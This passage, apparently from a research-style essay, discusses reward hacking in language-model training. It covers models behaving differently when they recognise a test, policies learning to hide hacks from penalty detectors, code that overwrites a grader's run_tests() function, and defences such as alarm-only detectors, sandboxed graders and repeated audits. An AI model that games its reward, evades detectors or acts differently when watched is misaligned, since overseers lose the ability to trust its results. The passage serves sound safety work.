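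Recognizing a test may make some models behave better and others worse. The Alignment Forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* cites evidence that a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested, and more when researchers suppressed such remarks. The post argues that recognizing a test can also make a model misbehave more, in which case an audit would overstate how often the model hacks in ordinary use.

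Either way, a thousand audit attempts without a hack put an upper limit on the hack rate only for tasks that look like the audit. Penalties could make this problem worse. If developers catch and penalise hacks only in recognisable tests, a policy gets the most reward by hacking everywhere else. Nobody has shown that this caused Fable 5.2's behaviour.

### Security's experience with adapting opponents

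A security engineer could reply that changing targets are nothing new. Some developers use anti-fuzzing techniques, such as adding delays to code that ordinary users rarely reach, so that an attacker's fuzzer gets through fewer inputs. Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects an analyst's sandbox. Malware authors also release new variants once antivirus products recognise the old ones, so a malware detector gradually loses accuracy unless its maker retrains it on recent samples.

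Some lessons from malware detection also apply to reward hacking. Developers can test a hack detector on outputs from later in training than the examples it learned from, just as antivirus makers need to test on newer malware than their detectors learned from. Developers can also remove obvious signs of a test from the prompt and the file system.

But a policy in training adapts differently from anti-fuzzed programs and malware. An anti-fuzzed program stays the same once its developer has released it, and a malware author needs time to write a new variant, while the policy in the coding experiment received 256 new rewards at every step. However, an AI developer controls what the policy can learn from and can keep a detector's verdicts out of the reward, whereas an antivirus company can't stop criminals from buying its product and testing their malware against it.

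### Keeping the detector out of the reward

A developer can choose to use a detector only as an alarm. When it flags a hack, people inspect the run, repair the grader and perhaps restart training from an earlier snapshot. With this approach, training gives the policy no direct incentive to evade the detector.

Using the detector to choose between finished models still creates some selection pressure toward hidden hacks. Of ten runs, the one with the fewest flags may have the fewest hacks, or its hacks may be the best hidden. This pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty during training, because the developer makes only one choice among ten runs, while a penalty throughout a 400-step run would give the policy feedback on 102,400 outputs. The pressure grows if the developer keeps adjusting and restarting training until the flags stop.

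A detector kept in reserve can become less accurate even when the policy trains only against another detector. Wong and colleagues tested three other language-model judges on outputs from three runs in which Qwen3 235B had supplied the penalty. Those judges' accuracy had also dropped, by 30% to 34%, although the policy had never trained against them. Language-model judges seem to share weaknesses, so a reserve detector should be of a different kind, such as a set of hidden tests.

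### The grader stays a program

The fourth premise still holds for the grader. A bug that an audit finds before training will still be there afterwards, and the developer can replay the input that exposed it. In the coding environment, the developer could run the submitted code in a separate process, where it can't replace `run_tests()`. Trying to overwrite the function would then earn no reward, no matter how well the policy had learned to hide the attempt from a judge.

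Repairing the grader is also a better use of a detector's findings than penalising overwriting. The penalty works only when the detector catches the overwriting, and it takes reward away from some honest answers. A repair applies to every answer, and it shouldn't penalise honest ones if the developer has checked it against honest solutions.

Even an unchanged grader can become less reliable as the policy produces new kinds of answers. An audit covers only the attacks that were tried, and the loops of attack and repair described earlier left many graders open to stronger attackers. So developers can repeat the audit during training, using the latest snapshot of the policy as one of the attackers, and permanently add every exploit the audit finds to the grader's tests.
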